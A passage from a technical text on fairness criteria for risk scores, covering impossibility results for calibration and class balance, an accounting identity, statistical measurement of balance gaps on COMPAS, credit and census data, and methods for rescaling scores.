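Balance in a single class may be enough if false alarms do much more harm than misses, or the reverse. Kleinberg and colleagues left open the question of when a calibrated score can achieve balance in just one class. Two of them answered it a year later with Pleiss and colleagues.

A calibrated score can be made less informative without losing calibration, for example by replacing some people's scores with the group's base rate. Making it more informative takes better data. So the average score of $a$'s positives can be anything from $p_a$, which a constant score gives, up to the average under the best available score. For $b$'s positives, the range starts at $p_b$. If $a$ has the higher base rate, the ranges overlap only when the best score for $b$ gives its positives an average of at least $p_a$. Similarly, balance in the negative class requires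 that the best score for $a$ give its negatives an average of at most $p_b$.

McNamara's model meets neither condition. Reoffenders among the other defendants have an average score of 0.474, below the black base rate of 0.541, and black non-reoffenders have an average score of 0.478, above the other defendants' base rate of 0.399. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem with COMPAS. They could not equalize the average scores of black and white non-reoffenders while keeping calibration, because even giving every white defendant the same score would have left the average for white non-reoffenders too low.

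In the two-value example, each balance condition is only just possible. Giving everyone in A a score of 0.5 equalizes the positives at 0.50, but it also raises the average of A's negatives from 0.32 to 0.50, which widens the gap in the negative class from 0.085 to 0.265. This side effect is unavoidable because closing one gap means making the score worse for one group, which moves that group's average in the other class further from the other group's.

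Pleiss and colleagues extend the theorem to weighted sums of the two error rates. If the base rates differ and two calibrated scores have equal costs under two different weightings, both scores must be perfect. The weights may depend on the group, but the result holds only for weightings that stay different once the scores are calibrated. For example, one cost could be $p_g(1-m_{1,g})$, the generalized false-negative rate times the share of positives, and the other $(1-p_g)m_{0,g}$, the generalized false-positive rate times the share of negatives. These two costs are always the same number for calibrated scores, so if the groups are equal in one, they are equal in the other. In the two-value example, both costs are 0.16 in both groups, although the scores are far from perfect.

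### What a balanced score does to the base rates

A score that is balanced but not calibrated can't reproduce the difference in base rates between groups. The groups' average scores differ by $(p_a-p_b)(m_1-m_0)$, where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the base rates and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average scores of positives and negatives. The factor $m_1-m_0$ is less than 1 unless the score is perfect.

McNamara derives this for the randomised rule that makes a positive decision with probability $S$, so the factor $m_1-m_0$ is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. When the factor is 0, the predictions satisfy statistical parity, and when it is 1, they differ between groups by as much as the base rates do. McNamara calls anything in between "partially equalized outcomes", which equalized odds always produces when the base rates differ and the predictions are informative but imperfect.

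Balance can drastically shrink the difference between groups' average scores. Over all defendants in McNamara's test data, reoffenders have an average score of 55.7% and non-reoffenders 41.4%, a difference of 14.3 percentage points. The groups' base rates differ by 14.2 points. A balanced score that separated reoffenders from non-reoffenders equally well would preserve only 14.3% of that base-rate difference, or 2.0 points, so at least one group's average score would be about 6 points or more away from its base rate. A more accurate score, with a larger difference between the class averages, would preserve more of the base-rate difference. McNamara compares partially equalized outcomes to affirmative action, because imperfect predictions that preserve the full difference are unfair to atypical members of a group, such as non-reoffenders in a group with a high reoffending rate.

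### When the conditions hold approximately

No real score meets any of these conditions exactly, so an impossibility theorem for exact equality would matter little if a small tolerance could get around it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore allow a relative error of $\varepsilon$ in each condition. One group's class average may differ from the other's by a fraction $\varepsilon$, and at each score the number of positives may differ from the sum of the scores by a similar fraction. (As printed, their calibration condition has $1-\varepsilon$ as both the lower and the upper limit. The upper limit should be $1+\varepsilon$.) They prove that either the base rates differ by at most $f(\varepsilon)$, or the positives in both groups average at least $1-f(\varepsilon)$, where

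$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\bigl(1,\; 3\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\tfrac34\bigr).$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this gives $0.1 \times 1.05 = 0.105$. If a score meets all three conditions to within 1%, then either the base rates are within 10.5 percentage points of each other or the positives in both groups have an average score of at least 0.895. The recorded base rates in Broward County are 12 points apart, so such a score would have to give reoffenders of both races an average of at least 0.895, and no score for predicting crime comes close to that.

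The 0.105 does not limit the balance gaps or the share of wrong predictions. A high average score among the positives is also weak evidence of accuracy when most people are positive. If 90% of a group belongs to the positive class, a constant score of 0.9 is calibrated and gives the positives an average above 0.895, but the negatives also average 0.9. The function also grows quickly with the tolerance. It is already 0.32 at a tolerance of 5%, which is more than most differences in base rates, and it exceeds 1 above about 22%, so the theorem no longer excludes anything there.

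There is a simpler and sharper bound. Suppose each group's average score equals its base rate. Then the formula that splits the difference in overall averages into parts becomes

$$p_a(m_{1,a}-m_{1,b}) + (1-p_a)(m_{0,a}-m_{0,b}) = (p_a-p_b)(1-r_b).$$

The left side is a weighted average of the two balance gaps, so at least one of them must be as large as $|p_a-p_b|(1-r_b)$. If neither gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, the product is at most $\varepsilon$, so at least one of its factors is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This is essentially where the square root in $f$ comes from. The product gives a stronger bound than the either-or statement. For example, with base rates 10 points apart and $r_b=0.15$, one of the gaps must be at least 0.085. The theorem with $\varepsilon=0.01$ does not rule this case out, because 0.10 is less than 0.105.

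Other approximate versions give much looser bounds. Pleiss and colleagues bound the error rates by a constant times the tolerance, but for base rates of 51% and 39% the constant exceeds $10^{15}$. They use the bound only to prove that the result degrades smoothly. Smola and Smola show that if a calibrated score meets $m$ well-chosen criteria for having equal distributions within each class, its average distance from the outcome is at most $1/(\sqrt{m+1}\,|p_a-p_b|)$. With base rates 12 points apart, the bound falls below 0.1 only after about 6,900 criteria, although the two balance conditions alone force the distance to zero.

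Allowing small violations can still make the conflict unimportant in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models approximately satisfied several incompatible criteria once a slight tolerance was allowed. This is compatible with the theorem, because if two groups' base rates are 5 percentage points apart, scoring everyone at their own group's base rate is calibrated and produces balance gaps of only 0.05. Whether the conflict matters depends mainly on how far apart the base rates are and how well the score predicts.

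### Equal base rates

When both groups have the same base rate $p$, the variance formulas give gaps of $(V_a-V_b)/p$ in the positive class and $-(V_a-V_b)/(1-p)$ in the negative class. A calibrated score is therefore balanced exactly when its variance is the same in both groups, and balance in one class implies balance in the other. A constant score meets this condition because its variance is zero in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues ask whether a more informative score can also meet it.

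Suppose half of each group is positive. In group $a$, half the people have a risk of 0.1 and half a risk of 0.9. In group $b$, the risks are 0.4 and 0.6, again in equal numbers. If everyone's score is their own risk, the positives average 0.82 in $a$ and 0.52 in $b$. If instead everyone in $a$ gets 0.5 and $b$ keeps its scores, the averages are 0.50 and 0.52. Both scores are calibrated, and they favour different groups. Now use the individual risks for a random sixteenth of $a$ and 0.5 for everyone else in it. The positives in $a$ then average

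$$\tfrac{1}{16}(0.82) + \tfrac{15}{16}(0.50) = 0.52,$$

the same as in $b$. The negatives average 0.48 in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a random mixture of two calibrated scores is calibrated, and that as the proportions change, the gap between the two groups' average scores for positives moves steadily from one score's gap to the other's. So a non-constant score can meet all three conditions exactly when one non-constant calibrated score gives $a$'s positives an average at least as high as $b$'s, and another gives them an average no higher than $b$'s.

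Balancing the scores in the example raises the average distance between score and outcome in $a$ from 0.18 to 0.48, and fifteen out of sixteen people in $a$ get a score that doesn't depend on the information available about them. No better solution exists, because the average score of $b$'s positives can't exceed 0.52 with the available information.

Some institutions will reject a lottery and insist that people with the same recorded features get the same score. Deciding whether a non-constant score can then meet all three conditions is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to solve every case quickly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list add up to a given target. They build a group $a$ whose people can receive non-constant scores in only one way, which fixes the average score that $b$'s positives must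 reach. For each number on the list, group $b$ contains a pair of feature types with nearly equal risks. Giving both types in a pair the same score lowers the average of $b$'s positives by an amount proportional to that number. The averages match only if the numbers for the pairs scored this way add up to the target. The proof encodes the numbers as tiny differences between risks, so it doesn't show that approximate balance is hard to find.

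If randomization is allowed, how hard it is to find the most accurate score that meets all three conditions appears to be an open question in general, but two special cases are easy. If the features reveal each person's group, the scorer can take the best calibrated score for each group, then mix the higher-variance score with the base rate until the variances match, as in the example. If the list of permitted scores is fixed in advance, all the conditions are linear in the shares of each feature type that receive each score, so linear programming can find the best assignment efficiently. The remaining problem is choosing the scores themselves when the groups share features and the scorer may not use group membership.

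### An accounting identity

An impossibility theorem rules out a perfect score but gives no way to compare two imperfect ones. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, by Hadi Elzayn and Jacob Goldin, replaces the theorem with an equation that every globally calibrated score satisfies. Global calibration means that among all people with score $s$, a share $s$ are positive, though the share within each group may differ from $s$.

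Let $\pi_y$ be the share of group $a$ among people with outcome $y$, and $\pi(s)$ its share among people with score $s$. Elzayn and Goldin measure imbalance by

$$B = \sum_{y=0,1} P(Y=y)\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y)\,\bigl(m_{y,a}-m_{y,b}\bigr)$$

and miscalibration by

$$C = \sum_s P(S=s)\,\pi(s)\bigl(1-\pi(s)\bigr)\,\bigl(P(Y=1 \mid S=s,G=a)-P(Y=1 \mid S=s,G=b)\bigr).$$

The weights are largest for outcomes and scores that are common and that include both groups in similar numbers. The identity is

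$$B + C = E[(Y-S)^2]\,(\pi_1-\pi_0).$$

The right-hand side, called the total unfairness budget, is the mean squared error times the difference between $a$'s share of the positives and its share of the negatives.

To derive it, let $A$ be 1 for members of group $a$ and 0 for everyone else. A difference in averages between the groups, multiplied by $\pi(1-\pi)$, is a covariance with $A$. So $B$ is the average covariance of $S$ and $A$ among people with the same outcome, and $C$ is the average covariance of $Y$ and $A$ among people with the same score. Any covariance equals the average covariance within subgroups plus the covariance of the subgroup averages. Splitting people by score, and using the fact that $Y$ averages $S$ at each score, gives

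$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A) = C + \mathrm{Cov}(S,A).$$

Splitting them by outcome gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,A) = B + \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(E[S \mid Y],\,E[A \mid Y]\bigr).$$

Since $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)$ also equals $\mathrm{Cov}(Y, E[A \mid Y])$, combining the equations leaves

$$B + C = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(Y-E[S \mid Y],\; E[A \mid Y]\bigr).$$

With a yes-or-no outcome, both terms inside this covariance take only two values. When $Y$ goes from 0 to 1, the left term changes by $1-(m_1-m_0)$ and the right term changes by $\pi_1-\pi_0$. Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are now averages over everyone. The covariance is the product of these two changes and $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. The variance formulas give $m_1-m_0=\mathrm{Var}(S)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, so the covariance equals $\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(S)\bigr)(\pi_1-\pi_0)$. For a globally calibrated score, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(S)$ is the mean squared error.

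The impossibility theorem follows. If the score is calibrated within groups and balanced, $B$ and $C$ are zero, so either the error is zero or the base rates $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are equal.

We can also apply the identity to the COMPAS dispute, using ProPublica's counts and, as before, a score of 0.62 for a flag and 0.32 for no flag. With black defendants as group $a$, the parts of the identity are as follows.

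| Difference between black and white defendants | Size | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate, flagged | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| Reoffending rate, not flagged | 0.061 | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
| Average score, reoffenders | 0.059 | 0.104 | 0.0062 |
| Average score, non-reoffenders | 0.064 | 0.132 | 0.0085 |

The products add up to 0.0263, which equals the mean squared error (0.226) multiplied by the difference in shares (0.116). Miscalibration makes up 44% of this total and imbalance 56%. Giving everyone the overall base rate as a score would produce a total of 0.0289, so the flags reduce the total by only 9% compared with that baseline.

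I think "total unfairness" is a misleading name for this sum, because it combines two disparities as if they were the same kind of harm, even though they favour different groups. Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same flag status, so the score was too lenient on them by the standard of calibration. By the standard of balance it was too harsh on them, because they had higher average scores than white defendants with the same outcome.

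Gaps with opposite signs can also cancel. In the example with equal base rates, giving everyone their own risk as a score produces a gap of 0.30 in the positive class and $-0.30$ in the negative class. The total is zero, so a regulator who looked only at the total would miss the gaps, even though the score is far from balanced. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that the identity is signed and say they don't mean to imply that such offsets are ethically acceptable.

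The identity implies that, in a given population, the total of miscalibration and imbalance depends on the score only through its mean squared error. The total rises and falls with that error, so a change to the score that leaves the error the same can reduce miscalibration only by increasing imbalance, or the reverse. This helps explain why Andrew Bell and colleagues found in 2023 that more accurate models make it easier to satisfy several criteria approximately.

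Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other datasets, using four types of model and gradually adding features. The measured totals closely matched the predicted ones. Since the identity follows from algebra, this mainly shows that errors from sampling and from grouping scores into bins were small. Their experiments with methods for making models fairer are more informative. Reducing one kind of violation tended to increase another and to raise the total by making predictions less accurate. When they penalized only the gap among reoffenders in the COMPAS data, the gap among non-reoffenders changed sign.

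For outcomes with more than two values, the step from the covariance to the mean squared error fails, and the impossibility theorem can fail too. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. Group $a$ makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, and within each half membership is unrelated to the outcome. The average outcome is 0.7 in $a$ and 0.3 in $b$, and the score is imperfect. Yet the score is calibrated within both groups, and it is balanced because people with the same outcome always get the same score. They prove that the conflict returns if $a$'s share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average score never changes faster than the outcome does. The example violates the second condition because the score jumps by 0.5 at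 the midpoint.

Reducing the outcome to yes or no can bring the conflict back. Suppose we record only whether the outcome exceeds 0.6 for the same people. The calibrated score based on the two halves is now 0 for the lower half and 0.8 for the upper half. The positives all score 0.8, but the negatives average 0.51 in $a$ and 0.02 in $b$.

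## Measuring balance on real scores

To measure a balance gap, we need a sample of people whose score, group and true outcome we know. For class $y$, the estimate is the difference between two sample averages:

$$\hat\Delta_y = \bar S_{y,a}-\bar S_{y,b}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta_y)=\sqrt{\frac{s_{y,a}^2}{n_{y,a}}+\frac{s_{y,b}^2}{n_{y,b}}}.$$

Here $n_{y,g}$ is the number of people in group $g$ with outcome $y$, and $s_{y,g}$ is the standard deviation of their scores. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the estimate and the true gap. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. The formula assumes that the people in the sample are independent and that none of their data was used to train the model. Models often fit their training data too closely, which pushes the average scores of positives and negatives further apart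 than they would be for new people.

This is an ordinary comparison of two means, except that both means come from people with the same outcome. For this reason, Makhlouf and colleagues list the older difference-of-means test as a variant of balance.

### Why the smallest cell matters most

Two groups and two outcomes make four cells, and each gap compares two of them. In ProPublica's counts, the smallest cell contains the 966 white defendants who reoffended. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the gap among reoffenders is 0.197, with a standard error of

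$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{1901}+\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{966}} \approx 0.019,$$

so the confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.23. The white reoffenders account for 71% of the variance under the square root. Data on twice as many black reoffenders would only reduce the standard error to 0.018, but twice as many white reoffenders would reduce it to 0.015. In the corrected counts from *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, only 644 white defendants reoffended. The gap hardly changes, at 0.209, but its standard error rises to 0.023.

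When an outcome is rare and one group is small, even a large dataset can contain too few people to measure balance precisely. Suppose 10% of patients belong to the smaller group and 5% of each group has a disease. Then one patient in 200 is a sick member of the smaller group. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, estimating the gap in average scores between sick patients in the two groups to within 0.02 requires about 430 sick patients from the smaller group, or about 85,000 patients in all.

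Textbook examples can mislead because their samples are small. Garg and colleagues illustrate fairness measures with 100 imaginary borrowers and a model that correctly identifies 28 of 40 good borrowers in one group and 8 of 20 in the other. The gap is 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.56. They acknowledge that real assessments would need much larger samples.

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, the weight on each class's balance gap is proportional to $1/\mathrm{SE}^2$ if scores vary equally in all cells. Elzayn and Goldin's summary of imbalance therefore gives the most weight to the most precisely estimated gap. This makes the summary statistically stable, but it can hide a large gap in a class where one group has few members. They mention the largest absolute gap as an alternative for a regulator who worries about this.

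### COMPAS scores by race and outcome

Becker and colleagues applied their measure, the average absolute difference in error rates over all thresholds, to the COMPAS scores. This average equals the absolute balance gap, as a share of the score range, if one group has the higher rate at every threshold. That was the case for COMPAS in both classes, so their figures are also balance gaps:

| | Gap as a share of the range | Gap in points |
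|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 0.163 | 1.5 |
| Non-reoffenders | 0.152 | 1.4 |

Black defendants had the higher average risk score in both classes. Becker and colleagues give no standard errors, but we can bound them. A score confined to a range of length 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with ProPublica's counts the standard errors are at most 0.020 for reoffenders and 0.018 for non-reoffenders. Both gaps are more than eight times as large, so chance in the sampling of defendants can't explain them.

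Chouldechova translated the scores into hypothetical prison sentences. Under one of her policies, the sentence rises linearly with the score from the legal minimum to the legal maximum, so a balance gap produces a proportional gap in time served. If the range is a year wide, gaps of 0.163 and 0.152 come to about 2.0 and 1.8 months. In her own calculation, black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants among both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. The differences were statistically significant at every level of offence except the most serious, where she had few cases. She gave all defendants the same prior record to isolate the effect of the scores.

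She also reports that the average scores of all black and all white defendants differ by 0.60 standard deviations. This comparison does not separate defendants by outcome, so it measures a departure from statistical parity and includes the effect of different base rates.

### Credit and income

*Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) gives an often-cited example of a score that is balanced in only one class. Verma and Rubin trained a logistic regression on 1,000 German loan applicants to estimate each person's probability of good credit. They compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women, because the data include no single women. Among applicants with good credit, the average score was 0.72 for both sexes. Among those with bad credit, it was 0.61 for men and 0.52 for women. They concluded that the score was balanced for the positive class but favoured men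 in the negative class.

The other figures show that 0.61 and 0.52 are probabilities of good credit, although the paper's wording suggests at one point that they are probabilities of bad credit. The paper's error rates and approval rates imply that about 69% of the men and 65% of the women had good credit. Combining the class averages in these proportions gives overall average scores of 0.69 and 0.65. The score therefore matches the base rates on average, as a calibrated score would, but separates good from bad credit better for women than for men.

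Verma and Rubin report no standard errors or cell sizes. Suppose about 50 of the men and 100 of the women had bad credit, and scores had a standard deviation of 0.2. The gap of 0.09 would then have a standard error of 0.035 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.16. With 100 men and 200 women with good credit, the interval around the gap of zero would be ±0.05. Averages that agree to two decimals are weak evidence of balance in such a small sample.

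According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the loans date from 1973 to 1975 and the coding information for the widely used version contains severe errors, so even the division into men and women may be unreliable. The 300 bad credits are also heavily oversampled, so a model trained on the data overestimates the probability of bad credit in the real population. This changes the scale of the scores and the size of the gaps, although oversampling a class doesn't bias the average of a fixed score within that class.

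Becker and colleagues used the same data to compare men and women, and tested their results by permutation, which means repeatedly shuffling the group labels among people with the same outcome and recomputing the disparity. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles produce a disparity at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. In their 300 test cases, the disparity in ranks was 0.083 among good borrowers, with a p-value of 0.04, and 0.092 among bad borrowers, with a p-value of 0.09. The evidence is weaker for bad borrowers even though their disparity is larger, presumably because there are far fewer of them.

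They then retrained the model without the applicants' sex, and the disparities fell to 0.048 and 0.025, with p-values of 0.32 and 0.99. A high p-value means only that chance could produce a disparity of this size, and in a small sample chance can produce quite large ones, so these results do not show that the new model is balanced. To support a claim of balance, the whole confidence interval for each disparity has to lie within a tolerance chosen in advance.

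Permutation tests can also give wrong results when they compare averages. Shuffling creates groups with the same score distribution, so the test is exact only for the hypothesis that the distributions are identical. Suppose 100 people in one group have scores with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 1,000 in the other have a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the gap between the averages is 0.030, but the shuffled gaps vary by only about 0.014, so the test will often reject balance even when the true averages are equal. Dividing the observed gap and each shuffled gap by its own standard error largely solves this.

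A larger dataset, Adult, contains records of 32,561 people from a US census survey, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Becker and colleagues tested three models on 30% of these records. All three gave women lower scores than men in both classes, so the disparities in scores are again balance gaps.

| Model | High earners, score | Low earners, score | High earners, rank | Low earners, rank |
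|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.161 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| The same without sex | 0.104 | 0.098 | 0.069 | 0.121 |
| XGBoost | 0.087 | 0.101 | 0.057 | 0.143 |

XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had smaller gaps and higher accuracy than the logistic regression trained on the same features. The logistic regression's gap was larger among high earners when measured in scores, but larger among low earners when measured in ranks. Most people had low scores, so a small difference in score at the bottom of the scale moved a person past many others in rank.

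### A test statistic of 122

In November 2025, Animesh Joshi reported far more certain results in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*. Joshi trained four models on data from the US National Institute of Justice to predict who would return to prison. Among people who stayed out of prison, the average predicted risk was 0.021 to 0.043 higher for Black people than for white people. The paper labels these gaps "positive class" because Joshi codes staying out of prison as the positive outcome. With $Y=1$ for returning to prison, they are gaps in the negative class.

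| Model | Gap, did not return | Test statistic | Gap, returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.021 | −52 | 0.123 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.042 | −101 | 0.259 |
| Random forest | 0.043 | −122 | 0.218 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.038 | −79 | 0.321 |

The test statistics are negative because Joshi subtracted the black average from the white average. A statistic above about 2 or below about -2 is usually enough to call a result significant.

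The paper gives the sample size as 250,000, but its tables of predictions cover only 25,750 people, 10,949 of them white and 14,801 black. Joshi used 250-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into 250 parts, or folds, and scores the people in each fold with a model trained on the other 249. Each fold therefore contains about 103 people. Joshi computed each group's average score in every fold and compared the 250 white averages with the 250 black averages in a t-test, as if they were independent measurements.

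Any two of the cross-validation models share almost all their training data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, explain that results from different folds are therefore correlated and that the usual estimate of their variance is too small. They studied prediction error, but the same reasoning applies to a difference in average scores. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) warns that the popular cross-validated t-test has no guarantee of correctness. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that, across 1,833 datasets, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 55% of the time.

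The best-known remedy is the Nadeau–Bengio correction. For $R$ differences with mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, it replaces the usual test statistic with

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d\sqrt{\dfrac1R+\dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}},$$

where the added fraction is the size of the test set divided by that of the training set. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), 50 differences have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040, and each test set is a ninth the size of its training set. The correction lowers the statistic from 4.42 to 1.73 and raises the p-value from 0.00006 to 0.09. The remedy is incomplete, however. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, it raised the coverage of the intervals only to about 76%, and the widest intervals tested reached 87%.

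With 250 folds, the added fraction is only 1/249, so the correction increases the standard error by about 40%. This would reduce a statistic of 122 to 86, which is still large, so overlapping training sets are not the main problem with Joshi's figures.

A test statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, so the reported ones imply standard errors between 0.00035 and 0.0005. For comparison, suppose that half of each group stayed out of prison and that scores had a standard deviation of 0.2. Then the ordinary formula gives

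$$0.2\sqrt{\frac{1}{5475}+\frac{1}{7400}} \approx 0.0036,$$

which is seven to ten times larger, even though it treats everyone as independent. Splitting people into folds does not make the estimate more precise. Each fold would contain about 22 white and 30 black people who stayed out, so its gap would be very noisy, and averaging 250 such gaps gives a standard error of about 0.0036 again. The reported values would require scores with a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.03 within each group, which would mean that the models barely distinguished between people. Even a sample of 250,000 would leave the standard error two to three times too large to match them.

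The standard error is 0.0036, so the gaps are 6 to 12 standard errors from zero, or 4 to 9 after the Nadeau–Bengio correction. They are probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported statistics suggest. The gaps are also small compared with the COMPAS gaps. A test statistic does not show this because it grows with the sample size for any nonzero gap.

The gaps among people who returned to prison are harder to believe. A gap of 0.321 for gradient boosting means the groups' error rates differ by 32 percentage points on average over all thresholds. At the threshold Joshi used for decisions, they differ by only 2 points. This is mathematically possible but very odd, and someone should check the figures before relying on them.

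Cross-validation also measures something slightly different from what a court would need to know. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, it estimates the average error of models trained on other samples, not the error of the model at hand. Joshi's figures likewise describe 250 models, whereas a court would use one. A simpler way to test that one model is to score people whose data wasn't used to train it and apply the formula at the start of this section.

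### Distances between score distributions

The measure of Becker and colleagues catches disparities that cancel out in a balance gap. It is also a distance between whole score distributions. Let $F_{y,g}(t)$ be the share of people in group $g$ with outcome $y$ who score at most $t$. For scores from 0 to 1, the disparity in class $y$ is

$$W_y = \int_0^1 \bigl|F_{y,a}(t)-F_{y,b}(t)\bigr|\,dt.$$

This is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, it is the smallest average distance we have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other. When the groups are the same size, we can compute it by sorting each group's scores, pairing them in order, and averaging the absolute differences within pairs.

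In the earlier example, one group's positives all score 0.6 and the other's score 0.3 or 0.9. Each score in the second group has to move by 0.3 to match the first group's, so the distance is 0.30 although the balance gap is zero.

Becker and colleagues also split the distance into two parts, one from thresholds where the first group has the higher rate and one from thresholds where the second does. The parts sum to the distance, and their difference is the balance gap. Both parts are 0.15 in the example. For the COMPAS scores, one part was zero, so the distance gave no information beyond the two averages.

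Sampling errors push the distance upwards because it can't be negative. A balance gap can be positive or negative, so its sampling errors average out to zero. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each group has 50 people in the class, the estimated distance averages about 0.06 even when the true distributions are identical. This is why the disparity of 0.025 among bad borrowers could have a p-value of 0.99, meaning that nearly all the shuffled datasets had a disparity at least that large.

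Morgan and Pass (2019), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, want a condition that still holds after someone turns the scores into decisions. Equal distributions within each class guarantee this, but equal averages don't. For approximate equality, they limit the ratio between the groups' probabilities:

$$\left|\ln \frac{P(S=s \mid Y=y, G=a)}{P(S=s \mid Y=y, G=b)}\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and outcome } y.$$

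They choose ratios because small differences can hide blatant discrimination. Suppose a rule flags 1% of one group at random and nobody in the other. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the balance gap and the Wasserstein distance are both 0.01, but the ratio of the flag rates is infinite. For the COMPAS flags, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 0.65, because black non-reoffenders were 1.9 times as likely as white ones to be flagged. But ratios are hard to estimate for rare scores. If nobody in a small sample from one group gets a particular score, the estimated ratio is infinite whatever the true ratio is.

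### Rankings across groups

Officials often use scores to decide whom to deal with first, so what matters is who ranks above whom. The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. A perfect score has an AUC of 1 and random scores have an AUC of 0.5. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, draw the positive and the negative from different groups:

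$$\mathrm{xAUC}(a,b) = P(S_{1,a} > S_{0,b}),$$

where $S_{1,a}$ is the score of a random positive from group $a$ and $S_{0,b}$ that of a random negative from group $b$. The disparity is $\mathrm{xAUC}(a,b)-\mathrm{xAUC}(b,a)$. To estimate xAUC, one counts the share of all such pairs in the sample in which the positive has the higher score.

Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on COMPAS data for 6,167 people, holding out 30% of them for testing in each of 50 random splits. The AUC was 0.737 among black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so the model seemed slightly more accurate for black defendants. But a black reoffender had a higher risk score than a white non-reoffender in 81% of pairs, while a white reoffender had a higher score than a black non-reoffender in only 60%. The standard errors were 0.018 and 0.023. The model ranked 15 white reoffenders as safer than nearly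 all the black non-reoffenders.

Kallus and Zhou compared the risk scores of each group's members with those of people from either group who had the opposite outcome, to find out which outcome class contributes more to the disparity. White reoffenders scored higher than a random non-reoffender in 64% of pairs, and black reoffenders did in 77%. Black non-reoffenders scored lower than a random reoffender in 70% of pairs, and white non-reoffenders did in 78%. The difference is larger among reoffenders, so Kallus and Zhou conclude that the main problem is that the model gives white reoffenders risk scores that are too low.

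Sample size matters here as well. On the German credit data, the two xAUC values for applicants under 25 and older applicants differ by 0.094, with a standard error of about 0.057. For black and white people in the Adult data, the difference is 0.079, but its standard error is about 0.011.

An xAUC disparity can exist even if a score is balanced. Suppose every positive in group $a$ scores 0.6, half of the positives in group $b$ score 0.3 and the other half score 0.9, and every negative in both groups scores 0.4. Both balance gaps are zero. But every positive in $a$ outranks every negative in $b$, while only half of the positives in $b$ outrank the negatives in $a$, so the xAUC values are 1 and 0.5. If places in a treatment programme go to the people with the highest scores, half of the patients in $b$ who need treatment will be behind people in $a$ who don't.

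Balance gaps can also exist when xAUC shows no disparity. If positives and negatives score 0.9 and 0.1 in one group and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, the balance gaps are 0.3 and −0.3. Yet both values of xAUC are 1, because every positive outranks every negative. Becker and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where they moved the scores of two groups' good borrowers steadily further apart. Measures based on AUC and xAUC did not detect the growing disparity, because they count only whether a good borrower outranks a bad one, not by how much.

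## Building balanced scores and what it costs

The simplest way to close a balance gap is to rescale one group's scores after training the model. To give group $a$ the class averages of group $b$, replace each score $S$ in group $a$ with

$$S' = m_{0,b} + \frac{m_{1,b}-m_{0,b}}{m_{1,a}-m_{0,a}}\,\bigl(S-m_{0,a}\bigr).$$

This straight-line map sends $m_{0,a}$ to $m_{0,b}$ and $m_{1,a}$ to $m_{1,b}$. Because it is a straight line, it changes the class averages in the same way as individual scores. It works as long as the new scores stay between 0 and 1.

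In the two-value example, the formula happens to reduce to multiplying all of A's scores by about 0.735:

| | A, original | A, rescaled | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of people with a 20% risk | 0.20 | 0.147 | 0.20 |
| Score of people with an 80% risk | 0.80 | 0.588 | 0.80 |
| Average score of positives | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.32 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Average score of the whole group | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.32 |

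Both gaps are now zero, but the score is no longer calibrated. People in A with a true risk of 80% score 0.588, while people in B with the same risk score 0.8. An official who knows this has a reason to undo the correction by multiplying A's scores by 1.36.

Raising B's scores to A's averages instead would take a factor of 1.36, which turns 0.8 into 1.088, above the maximum score of 1. No other adjustment of B's scores works either, because they don't contain enough information to reach A's averages. B has only two score values, and A's two class averages determine what they must become. Randomising doesn't help, because only the average new score at each old value affects the class averages.

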